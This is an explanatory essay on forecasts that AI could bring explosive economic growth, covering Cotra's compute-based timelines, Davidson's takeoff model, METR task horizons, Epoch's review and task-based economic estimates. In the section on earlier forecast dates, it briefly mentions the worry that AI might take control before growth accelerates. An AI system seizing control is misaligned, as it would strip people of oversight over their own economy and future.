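From 1300 to 1450, plague halved England's population and wages rose a great deal. By 1630 both were back to almost exactly their 1300 levels, so productivity cannot have grown much in between. After that, wages and population began to rise together. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity growth was zero before 1600, 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860.

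This mostly supports Garfinkel's view. With Roodman's estimates, his smooth curve has world output almost tripling between 1300 and 1630, a period in which England ended up where it had started. England was only one country, recovering from plague, and Roodman's model allows for such shocks. But the Industrial Revolution began in England, and for more than three centuries before 1600 the English record shows no sign of the build-up that a long acceleration implies.

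Evidence on the causes of the Industrial Revolution also gives Garfinkel some support. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute much of the faster output growth to the declining importance of land, as steam power replaced energy that people had to grow. In Davidson's terms, an input that could not accumulate came to matter less, which raises returns to all other inputs. But land's share of production can fall to near zero only once. They also found that population responded slowly to income. Doubling real incomes raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points a decade, and a population needed more than a century to recover half its losses from a plague. A feedback loop that slow could matter over thousands of years, but it could have completed only one or two cycles between 1600 and 1860.

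The evidence is mixed. English productivity growth rose in two stages over two centuries, more gradually than a sudden step, though Garfinkel had allowed for a transition of that length. Bouscasse and colleagues note that they cannot rule out the tiny positive growth rate that Kremer's figures imply for 1200 to 1500. Data of this quality cannot distinguish an extremely slow acceleration from zero growth. Stephen Broadberry and colleagues, using different sources, had found slow growth in British income per person from 1270 onwards.

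Two other recent papers point to the same few centuries. *Augmenting the availability of historical GDP per capita estimates through machine learning* (2025) used a statistical model to fill gaps in the income record. It found that England and the Low Countries outgrew southern Europe between 1300 and 1800, and that Atlantic trade explains a large share of the difference. That fits Christiano's suggestion that world growth can seem to jump when a small, fast-growing region becomes a large part of the total. *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* (2025) counted English publications about how nature works and about practical techniques. Both kinds grew slowly from 1700 and much faster from the middle of the century, and publications on techniques sped up most. Neither paper covers the years before 1300, so the ancient figures that Garfinkel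 distrusted are as doubtful now as in 2020.

### What Karnofsky has argued since

Karnofsky joined Anthropic, the AI company that develops Claude, in 2025. Clearer Thinking's *The most important century (with Holden Karnofsky)* (2025) describes his work there as designing its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions the company should take as its models become more capable. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president and one of its founders, which gives him a large financial stake in the company. Anthropic already existed when he was writing the series, so the connection predates his job. It is relevant to how much weight readers give his probabilities, though it makes no difference to calculations they can check for themselves.

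In July 2025 he gave his fullest recent account of why progress might explode, in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. His reasons concern research and development, which he called humanity's superpower. He would expect trouble once AI matched the best human AI researchers, and was "50/50" on whether the 6 to 12 months after that would bring as much progress as several earlier years. A company with a few dozen excellent researchers would suddenly have the equivalent of a million, but only the same number of chips for their experiments. He doubted that the shortage of chips would hold progress back entirely, because companies already pay enormous sums for a few more top researchers and would reorganise their work around whatever needed less computing.

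The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked why more AI researchers should speed up progress when 50 years of hiring more human ones had not. Karnofsky agreed that discoveries get harder as a field matures, but expected the increase in researchers to be large enough to outweigh this. In Davidson's equation for technology, whether it does depends on φ. If research effort rises a thousandfold and stays there, progress at first runs a thousand times faster. With φ at −2, Davidson's value for the whole economy, progress returns to its old pace once technology has improved tenfold. With φ at 0.85, the estimate he cited for machine-learning software, technology would first have to improve by a factor of 10^20, and other limits would surely slow progress long before then. Karnofsky's argument is therefore much stronger for AI software than for technology in general.

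A month later, he returned to his 2021 argument on the Clearer Thinking podcast. *The most important century (with Holden Karnofsky)* (2025), a summary of the conversation, quotes him as saying that anyone who extrapolated the whole trend "would project explosive growth", and that "you could also expect things to collapse". He also repeated the point about atoms, this time for 10,000 years of growth. The summary gives the result as hundreds of today's economies per atom, which is far too low, since growth of 2% a year would give about 20 quadrillion.

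Karnofsky has repeated the historical argument and has also argued for fast progress on grounds that do not depend on it. He does not appear to have published a revision of the growth posts or a response to the new English estimates, though this does not show what he thinks of the estimates. In 2021 he said that better data could weaken his case, and the English estimates do weaken the part that relies on a long, smooth acceleration.

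## Forecasts from computing power and the rise in AI capabilities

The growth argument does not give a date for advanced AI. Karnofsky relied on Cotra's 2020 draft report for dates and called its method the best available. Cotra defined transformative AI by its effect on growth but used almost no growth data to forecast it. She estimated how much computing power it would take to train such a system, and then when someone could afford it.

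Earlier forecasts based on computing power had mixed results. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared computers with the human brain and predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used similar reasoning around 2000 and expected human-level AI in the late 2020s.

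### Cotra's calculation

Cotra set a threshold of 20 to 30% growth a year, assuming that people used the software everywhere it was profitable, so a system could still qualify if people were slow to adopt it.

The unit of computing power in these forecasts is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. OpenAI's GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated the training needs of a transformative system with a formula:

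training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations the system performs for each second of thinking. Cotra set it at about 10^16, ten times her central estimate for the human brain. P is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. She set it at about 3 × 10^14, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. K and α determine how many training examples a system with P parameters needs. H, the "effective horizon", is the length of one example, or how long the system must act before its trainers can tell whether it did well.

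GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion words and word fragments. Cotra's system would be about 1,700 times larger. With α at 0.8, the formula implies that it would need 1,700^0.8, or nearly 400, times as many examples, about 10^14 in total. If each example takes one second of thinking, training takes about 10^30 FLOP. If each takes a year, as it might for a skill like running a research project, training takes almost 4 × 10^37 FLOP. Cotra's own medians ran from about 10^31 to 10^38, depending on this thinking time, or horizon. She called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible.

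Cotra combined these estimates with three others. One was the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up, and another used the human genome as a guide to the number of parameters. The largest was the computation performed by all animal brains over evolution, nearly all of it in tiny worms. She gave most of the weight to the estimates from the formula. She also left a 10% chance that all the estimates were far too low, as Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains.

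Cotra turned this requirement into dates by assuming that better software would halve the computation needed about every two and a half years, that the price of computation would halve about as often, and that companies would spend more on their largest training runs. This gave a 15% chance that somebody could afford to train transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2050 and about 80% by 2100. The system itself might come a few years later.

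Cotra warned when she released the draft that the numbers were "very much in flux". She changed them two years later.

### The 2022 revision

By August 2022, Cotra's median forecast for transformative AI had moved from 2050 to 2040 (Stein-Perlman, 2022, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*).

| Probability of transformative AI | Date in the 2020 report | Date in the 2022 revision |
|---|---|---|
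| 10% | about 2032 | about 2026 |
| 15% | 2036 | 2030 |
| 35% | – | 2036 |
| 50% | about 2050 | 2040 |
| 60% | about 2064 | about 2050 |

The first reason Cotra (2022) gave for her update, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, was a change in the kind of system she was forecasting. She had originally pictured one that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, above all scientific research. She now thought it was enough to automate most of the work of AI research, because the resulting systems would soon be able to automate the rest. For example, if human researchers would need ten years to build an AI scientist, AI systems that made the field ten times faster would cut that to one year.

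The lower target also meant that a system might not need training on tasks that last for months, because writing and testing code gives quick feedback. Cotra had other reasons for revising the forecast. She had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by almost a factor of ten. Deep learning, the method behind nearly all recent AI, had kept improving with scale, and progress on several tests had been faster than forecasters expected.

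A few developments pointed the other way. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that the best use of a given amount of computation was to train smaller models on more data than GPT-3's designers had used. This raises α in Cotra's formula from 0.8 to 1, so a system of a given size needs more than four times as much data. One reader objected that finding a cheaper way to train could hardly make advanced AI more expensive. This is a weakness in the method, which fixes the system's size by analogy with the brain, so that a better way to train raises the estimated cost. Cotra was also surprised that companies had not done more to commercialise language models, though OpenAI released ChatGPT about four months later.

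Readers noticed that the new probabilities rose by ten points up to 2026, by five in the next four years, and by twenty in the following six. Cotra said her numbers were volatile. Taken literally, they imply that the probability for 2036 should fall from 35% to about 28% if 2026 ends without transformative AI. She has instead moved her forecast dates earlier. In a later comment she put her median at 2031 or 2032, for a milestone substantially weaker than the one in her report.

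### The inputs against measurements

In February 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten. He thought Cotra had been right, unusually for 2020, that AI would improve mainly through more computation. He attributed the forecast's late date mostly to one input. The table uses his comparison with Epoch AI's measurements. "Effective compute" is the computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software.

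| Growth per year | Assumed by Cotra | Measured by Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used in the largest training runs | about 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Software efficiency | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

In Alexander's summary, a transformative system would need about 10^12 times as much computing power as GPT-3. At 3.6-fold growth a year, reaching that level takes 22 years, until 2042. Cotra's own date was later, partly because she assumed that spending would eventually grow more slowly. At 10.7-fold growth a year, it takes 12 years, until 2032. Correcting only the software figure gives 2033, and correcting only the hardware figure gives 2038.

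Cotra said that software was the input she had researched least. She relied on a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that the computation needed to match an early image-recognition program fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not yet aim at it directly, as they can at a simple test. That adjustment explains only about a third of her error. The rest came from using image recognition as the test, which is an easy task. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks, where many improvements remain to be made.

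Records of individual systems support the hardware figure. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, some 1,600 times as much as GPT-3. That is an increase of a little over fourfold a year. The software figure is less certain. Researchers estimate it by comparing how much computation two models need to reach the same score on a test, so a company that trains its model with the test in mind will appear to have made more progress than it has.

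With that caution, six years of 10.7-fold annual growth from GPT-3 gives about 4.5 × 10^29 FLOP of training compute in mid-2026. This is roughly a twentieth of 10^31, the low end of Cotra's main range. At the same pace, training compute would reach the low end in a little over a year and the high end, 10^38, in another seven.

People who doubted Cotra at the time mostly erred further in the same direction. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) predicted several of her model's inputs. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, using their numbers moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2090. They disagreed with her most about how fast companies would increase their spending on computation. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* set aside their spending forecasts because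 those for 2024 already looked so wrong.

Alexander's critics thought he had been too kind to Cotra's forecast. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) argued that Cotra had badly misjudged how much computation human-level AI needs, which was always the hard part to estimate. Cotra had also judged that the algorithms of 2020 were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing other machines with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. David Schneider-Joseph, whom Alexander quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, objected that these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer in 2000 or 2040, so they contained little information about AI in 2020.

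Nobody can settle this yet because nobody has trained a transformative system, so the true computing requirement is unknown. When Alexander called the report's date twenty years too late, he was comparing it with what forecasters believe now. Measurements have contradicted the report's inputs, but so far its conclusion conflicts only with other forecasts. Under the definition of transformative AI, the original date would still be a remarkable success if the world economy were growing by 20% a year in 2050.

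### Davidson's takeoff model

Cotra treated progress in hardware and software as trends that would continue regardless of what AI could do. Davidson dropped that assumption in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He wanted to know how long "takeoff" would last, meaning the period in which AI goes from being useful to being able to do everything.

One reviewer, in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, summed up the report as a computer model of the whole economy that includes research on chips and software. In the model, companies spend money on chips, and chips and software together determine the effective compute of the largest training run. Effective compute determines what share of cognitive tasks AI can do, weighted by their economic value in 2022. AI then does some of the work of designing chips and writing software, which speeds up both. Once AI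 is visibly useful, investors also put in much more money, and the next training run is larger.

The model's results depend heavily on how much more effective compute it takes to get from an AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to one that can do all of them. Davidson's best guess was a factor of 10,000, with a further factor of 100 between 1% and 20%. He based this partly on how AI skills in different fields improve with scale and on how animal behaviour changes with brain size. If effective compute grew 2.5-fold a year, a 10,000-fold increase would take ten years. His estimate of about three years implies growth of more than 20-fold a year, which would have to come from the extra money and the AI researchers. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports that he expected AI well beyond human ability within a year after AI could do all cognitive tasks. With the model's standard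 settings, full automation arrives in about 2040.

John Crox's *The Takeoff Speeds Model Predicts We May Be Entering Crunch Time* (2025) reran Davidson's model with newer numbers. Changing only the growth rates, to Epoch AI's figures, moved the predicted date of full automation from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also judged that AI systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, which implied that full automation needed far less computation than Davidson had assumed. Changing only this requirement moved the date to 2032. Both changes together gave late 2028, and the average over several scenarios was 2030.

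| Input | Davidson's model in 2023 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of effective compute | 2.5-fold a year at the start | About 12-fold a year, by Crox's reading of Epoch AI |
| Effective compute needed for full automation | 10^36 FLOP | Unknown; Crox inferred 2 × 10^32 |
| Share of cognitive tasks AI can do | Rises with effective compute | No agreed measure; Crox guessed 2.5% of AI research tasks in late 2024 |
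| Investment | Speeds up once AI proves its value | Revenue and spending on chips have both risen steeply |
| Time from 20% to 100% | About three years | Not yet testable |

Growth in effective compute is the only one of these that has been measured directly, and it was almost five times faster than the model assumed. The evidence for the requirement of 2 × 10^32 is much weaker, because the figure combines a guess about 2024 systems with Davidson's guess about the distance from 1% to 100%.

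Crox's most aggressive scenario has already clearly failed, because it predicted full automation in 2026. The central scenario did better. It predicted that AI companies' revenue would grow three- to tenfold in 2025, and the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reached about $30.5 billion that December, five to seven times the level a year earlier, depending on the estimate used for 2024. For 2026, it predicted AI that could do at least 20% of AI research tasks, along with mass layoffs in some industries that employers would attribute to AI. American statistics show weak hiring of office workers, but no clear evidence that AI is the cause.

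Investment has responded to returns much as Davidson supposed, although the sums would be small compared with those his model requires near full automation. The share of tasks AI can automate is harder to judge, because the model counts tasks AI could readily do, whether or not people use AI for them.

An older measure of takeoff uses only data on economic output. In 2018 Paul Christiano, who only partly agreed with Garfinkel, defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. He likewise expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. An eight-year doubling requires growth of about 9% a year, and a four-year doubling about 19%. World output has grown by only about 22% in the seven years since 2019, so by Christiano's measure no takeoff has begun. The measure can't be used to predict when one might begin.

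### What AI could do by December 2026

The research organisation METR measures AI by the length of the tasks it can complete. A model's "time horizon" is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in about half of its attempts. This was a matter of seconds for GPT-3 in 2020, about an hour for the leading models in March 2025, and almost five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at the end of that year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. It also reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with a little over six months from 2019 to 2025.

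Cotra, who now works at METR, has found this hard to forecast even a few months ahead. In January 2026 she predicted on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that the horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. In a later post, *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she called her January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by December. METR's 27 hours is close to her January forecast, though the comparison is loose because the tasks have changed.

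She also doubted whether the measure would stay meaningful for much longer tasks. A one-hour repair to a program is a job for one person, but a team can divide a year-long project into pieces. If AI systems could reliably do 80-hour pieces, and others could divide up the work and keep good records, they might complete projects of almost any size. Cotra thought this would only partly work, because dividing a project cleanly is itself a long and difficult task.

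A more recent and extreme example comes from mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). That is about a century of continuous work by one agent. The proof allowed a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. In November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof that needs no such force, also made with heavy use of AI, as Terence Tao described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026).

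In May an OpenAI model also disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). In October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. Scott Aaronson described it in *The Mathocalypse* (2026).

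AI models have made similar progress on tests designed to be hard for them. The ARC-AGI tests consist of unfamiliar puzzles that people find easy. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on the second version in May 2025. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026. When the ARC Prize Foundation released *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) in March 2026, people could solve all of its games and the best models scored below 1%. In November, Astra scored 70.3% on the standard version and 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

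In January, Cotra predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would probably still be unable to write, from scratch, a paper fit for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. She was wrong about this by a wide margin. She was right that AI would solve the hardest problem at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, as two Chinese companies' systems got perfect scores in July.

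These abilities do not carry over evenly to ordinary work. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reported the results in mathematics and from METR alongside the finding that AI still struggled to run a business. AI does best on tasks whose answers a computer can check, which lets companies train systems by rewarding correct answers millions of times. Shops and hospitals have much less work of this kind, and most of the world's output comes from places more like them than like a mathematics department.

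### Earlier dates and unchanged growth

Forecasters have moved their dates for advanced AI from the middle of the century to the next few years, while world growth has stayed at about 3%. This is partly because the forecasts describe different things.

| Year of forecast | Forecaster | What has to happen | Median or central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Cotra | AI could raise world growth to 20–30% a year | about 2050 |
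| 2022 | Cotra | AI does most of the work of AI research, making progress many times faster | 2040 |
| 2023 | Davidson | AI can do all cognitive tasks | about 2040 |
| 2025 | Crox | AI can automate the whole economy | 2030 |
| 2026 | Kokotajlo | A leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code | mid-2028 |

The move from 2050 to mid-2028 therefore overstates how much anyone's view of the economy has changed. Davidson and Crox are the most comparable forecasts in the table, because they used the same model and nearly the same target, and their dates are ten years apart. So faster growth of effective compute moved the forecasts earlier, and lower targets moved them further.

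Kokotajlo is the clearest example of the change in measure. He argued in 2020 that GDP was a poor guide to AI, and he now forecasts at the AI Futures Project, a research group he helped found. The group's target is the "Automated Coder" in the last row of the table. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median forecast for its arrival from late 2029 to mid-2028.

One of the group's methods starts from how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI now makes programmers twice as fast, a speed-up of 2, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20. He subtracted 1 from each, so that no help counts as zero, and assumed that the remainder doubles every five months. Going from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, so a start in mid-2026 gives a date in the spring of 2028. The starting point is disputed, since a METR study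 found speed-ups of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought its method had biased them downwards. Starting from 1.2 would delay the date by only about a year. The doubling time matters more, because if it were ten months, the date would be about the end of 2029 even from Kokotajlo's starting point.

According to a later update from the AI Futures Project, the group also made forecasts from METR's time horizons and from AI companies' revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. This agreement is only limited support for the dates, because the same people chose the parameters for all three methods. The forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as technically possible, with no government slowing it down.

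Other forecasters have done the same. *The case for AGI by 2030* reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, forecasts a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. Cotra's forecasts for 2026 include no threshold for world growth. She gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of the year, meaning that the leading company could fire its whole technical staff and its progress would slow by less than a quarter. As of December, no company is close to that, although AI now leads a good part of some labs' research.

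One good reason for the change is that a forecaster can check a task every few months, whereas growth figures come out yearly and are later revised. Another is Kokotajlo's old worry that AI might take control before growth accelerated. A third is Cotra's 2022 argument that automated AI research would lead quickly to everything else.

But the new targets no longer test the claim that made AI look so important to growth economists. By Davidson's formula, if AI had taken over a fifth of all tasks in the economy, and tasks could replace one another as easily as he assumed, output would be 1/(1 − 0.2)^2, or about 1.56, times as large. Nothing like that increase has appeared in world output. Either AI cannot yet do a fifth of the economy's tasks, or it can but businesses have not used it to do them, or output responds to automation much less than the formula implies.

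If AI merely lacks some abilities, growth should rise as AI gains them. If adoption is the obstacle, output could stay flat for years after an Automated Coder exists, then rise quickly. If the formula is wrong, AI could go on solving famous problems without growth ever reaching 20%.

Cotra still expects changes on the scale of her original definition. In *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan* (Wiblin, 2026), she saw a good chance that the years to 2050 would bring "10,000 years of progress". Of her 2026 milestones, the closest to a growth forecast is self-sufficient AI, her term for systems that could keep themselves running and multiply indefinitely if every human died. This would require mines, factories, power stations and robots as well as software. She gave it a 2.5% chance by the end of the year, a quarter of the chance she gave to automated AI research.

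## Epoch's 2023 review and the economists who expect small effects

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), funded by Open Philanthropy, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI asked whether AI that could do most or all of the work people do would lead to explosive growth, meaning that world output would grow by 30% a year. They counted only growth beyond the previous peak in output, which excludes a rebound from a disaster. They thought explosive growth this century was about as likely as not if such AI arrived, and considered any probability below 20% unreasonably low.

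Economists who add up AI's effects task by task have estimated much smaller gains, some below a tenth of a percentage point a year. The two sides mostly use the same equations but disagree about how much work will still need people, and for how long.

### Increasing returns

Erdil and Besiroglu began with the feedback loop in Davidson's report. In their version too, the direct effect of more capital and its effect through technology have to add up to more than 1. The second effect is 0.32 based on Bloom's data, so the first has to exceed 0.68, compared with 0.75 in Davidson's report. Their threshold is lower because researchers buy their equipment and AI labour from the rest of the economy, and better technology makes both cheaper.

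If AI could do all the work, the direct effect would be close to 1, and fixed inputs such as land could make up nearly a third of production before growth stopped accelerating. The argument does not require growth to have accelerated smoothly in ancient times. Erdil and Besiroglu counted the historical pattern in the model's favour, but found the argument persuasive without it.

### Growth from digital workers alone

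An economy could also reach 30% growth with no new ideas at all, if AI workers were cheap enough to build. In 2019 the average American worker used about $390,000 worth of buildings and equipment and produced about $111,000 a year. In the standard production function, a worker with less equipment produces less, but not proportionally less:

output per worker = 2,337 × (equipment per worker)^0.3

Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that an AI worker would cost about $15,000, based on Carlsmith's best guess for the computation a human brain performs and 2023 chip prices. The economy grows fastest if 70% of investment goes to AI workers and 30% to other equipment, which gives each AI worker about $6,400 of equipment. Each AI worker then produces about $32,400 a year, according to the formula. If the economy saves 20% of that, it has $6,500 a year to invest for each AI worker. A new AI worker and its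 equipment cost $21,400, so the stock of both and the economy's output grow by 30% a year.

This simple calculation leaves out depreciation. Erdil and Besiroglu assumed that AI chips last three years, and acknowledged that if all capital lost 30% of its value each year, the economy would have to save 40% of its output, as some East Asian countries have done. The table applies their formula to other costs, with saving fixed at 20%.

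| Cost of one AI worker | Growth without wear | Growth if everything loses 30% of its value a year |
|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | 6% | none |
| $50,000 | 13% | none |
| $15,000 | 30% | none |
| $5,000 | 65% | 35% |
| $1,500 | 150% | 120% |

The result therefore depends on the price of computing continuing to fall. If it halves every two and a half years, $15,000 becomes $5,000 in about four years. The cost could also be much higher, because Carlsmith's higher estimates for the brain lead to the $150,000 row and the sum leaves out robot bodies. An industrial robot for spot welding costs around $100,000.

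Another weakness is that AI workers, unlike additional people, do not buy goods. If their number doubles, the same people have to consume twice as much each. Erdil and Besiroglu accepted that this would make explosive growth much harder if AI failed to speed up research. They answered, as Davidson had, that raising everyone to the living standard of the rich would take no new technology.

### A large one-off gain

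Even if AI never changed the long-run growth rate, it might raise output fast enough for growth to pass 30% for some years. Suppose AI does 90% of tasks at almost no cost, and all workers and equipment move to the remaining 10%. Each remaining task then gets ten times the resources. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, output rises by another factor of ten because the automated tasks are so abundant, for a hundredfold increase in total. Spread over 17 or 18 years, that is about 30% a year.

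Erdil and Besiroglu trusted this argument less than the others. They had no good information about how many tasks would be left, and the same increase spread over 50 years would never count as explosive growth. They also estimated that all the computing hardware in the world could run at most 100 million AI workers, far too few to expand the labour supply massively.

### Nine objections

They then rated, in words, how likely each of nine objections was to prevent explosive growth. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to those words.

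| Objection | Main answer | Chance that it blocks explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | The gains are too large for every country to hold back for decades | 10–33% |
| Land, energy or equipment cannot grow fast enough | There is room for output to grow about a hundredfold | 10–33% |
| AI takes over tasks slowly | Most of the gain comes with the last tasks | 10–33% |
| AI is too unreliable to use unsupervised | About a quarter of tasks would have to stay with people | 10–33% |
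| Official statistics miss the growth | Agencies have made no large, systematic errors | 10–33% |
| Research gets harder than expected | Digital workers can bring growth without research | 1–10% |
| People prefer goods and services from other people | Output could still rise eightfold or more | 1–10% |
| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | None could replace labour in general | 1–10% |
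| Physics sets limits | The limits are still far away | 1–10% |

They expected AI regulation to work more like controls on nuclear weapons, which have slowed the weapons' spread without stopping it, than like the rules that held back nuclear power. Their historical example was England, which banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers took out machines, blueprints and workers anyway, and the government had repealed the bans by the 1840s.

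Erdil and Besiroglu first used history to estimate the chance that a scarce input would hold back growth. Growth rates rose roughly thirtyfold after the start of farming before one bottleneck, the fall in births, stopped the acceleration. From this, a simple statistical rule gives about a 40% chance that another bottleneck appears before growth rates rise another tenfold. They lowered this estimate after looking at particular inputs. Cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5% of habitable land, and the sunlight reaching Earth carries about a thousand times the energy people use. Equipment takes time to build, but China's economy grew by 10% a year for long periods and by about 15% in its best years, so 30% growth would need only a doubling of that best rate.

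Epoch's reviewers took slow automation as one of the most serious objections to explosive growth, especially if general-purpose robots prove difficult. Over an 80-year transition, output could rise 10,000-fold without growth passing about 12% a year. But they thought the transition could plausibly take 30 to 40 years at most, and steady automation does not produce steady growth. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and workers can move freely between them, reducing the human share of tasks from 50% to 49% raises output by 4%, while reducing it from 2% to 1% quadruples output.

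If the nine objections were independent, the ratings would put the chance that all of them fail between 9% and 57%, or at about 24% using the midpoint of each rating's range. Erdil and Besiroglu gave a range of 33% to 66% because they thought the objections would tend to fail together. For example, AI clever enough to get around scarce land would probably also get around slow robotics. This correction is sensible, but they did not calculate its size, and much of their final probability depends on it.

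### Acemoglu's calculation

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize, estimated how much AI would add to American productivity within ten years. He used a version of Hulten's theorem, which holds that the economy-wide gain from making some tasks cheaper is the share of tasks affected times the average cost saving.

About 20% of work, weighted by its value, consisted of tasks that AI could speed up. Acemoglu expected companies to find AI profitable for about 23% of those tasks within ten years, or 4.6% of all work. Experiments with early chatbots had found labour savings of about 27%, which is 14.4% of the total cost of a task because labour is a little over half of that cost. The gain in total factor productivity is therefore 4.6% × 14.4%, or 0.66% over the decade, which is about 0.07 percentage points a year.

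GDP would rise by somewhat more because higher productivity attracts investment. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives Acemoglu's estimate as 1.1% to 1.6% over ten years. MIT's Sloan business school contrasts his estimate with Goldman Sachs's forecast that AI would add 7% to world GDP over a decade.

The inputs reflect the chatbots of 2023, and AI has since become able to do much longer and harder tasks. But even much higher inputs give a modest gain. If companies used AI for all of the 20% of work that is exposed to it, and it saved 80% of the labour cost instead of 27%, the gain would be about 8.6% over ten years, or 0.8 percentage points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, also working from estimates of which tasks AI can do, estimated 0.5 to 1.3 points a year.

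A much larger estimate requires assuming a different kind of AI. Acemoglu counted cost savings on existing tasks but not new products or faster research, and Hulten's theorem, which he used, is accurate only for small changes. His figure does not contradict Erdil and Besiroglu's, because he was not estimating the effect of AI that could replace workers in general. His figure is also very hard to check, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics routinely revises productivity growth by more than 0.07 percentage points.

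### Why automating most tasks can add little

The Stanford economist Charles Jones and two co-authors developed the task model that Davidson used. Jones calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he argued that growth would accelerate only once machines had taken over the vast majority of them. His favourite example, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), is that a desktop computer is about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, yet its user is not 100 million times more productive.

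A journey follows the same logic. If a traveller spends a third of the time on a train and the rest on foot, an infinitely fast train shortens the trip by only a third, which makes the average speed 1.5 times higher. In an economy, let X be the output of the tasks AI takes over and Z the output of all the others, both measured relative to today, and let s be the first group's share of national income. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, total output Y follows the same rule as the journey:

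1/Y = s/X + (1 − s)/Z

For any elasticity σ below 1, the formula is

Y = [s × X^(−k) + (1 − s) × Z^(−k)]^(−1/k), where k = (1 − σ)/σ

As X goes to infinity, the first term disappears. If Z stays at 1, what remains is

Y = 1 / (1 − s)^(σ/(1−σ))

This is Davidson's formula for AI that takes over a share of tasks when workers do not move to other tasks. Jones and Tonetti (2026) applied it in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* with an elasticity of 0.3. They calculate that making software, about 2% of American GDP, infinitely productive would raise output by less than 1%. If AI did all the work that people can do at a computer, which they put at a third of GDP, output would rise by less than a fifth.

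If displaced workers and their equipment move to the remaining tasks, as Erdil and Besiroglu assumed, the exponent rises from σ/(1 − σ) to 1/(1 − σ) and the formula gives much larger numbers. The table shows output as a multiple of today's.

| Share of work AI takes over | σ = 0.3, nobody moves | σ = 0.3, everybody moves | σ = 0.5, nobody moves | σ = 0.5, everybody moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
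| 75% | 1.8 | 7.2 | 4 | 16 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 27 | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 720 | 100 | 10,000 |

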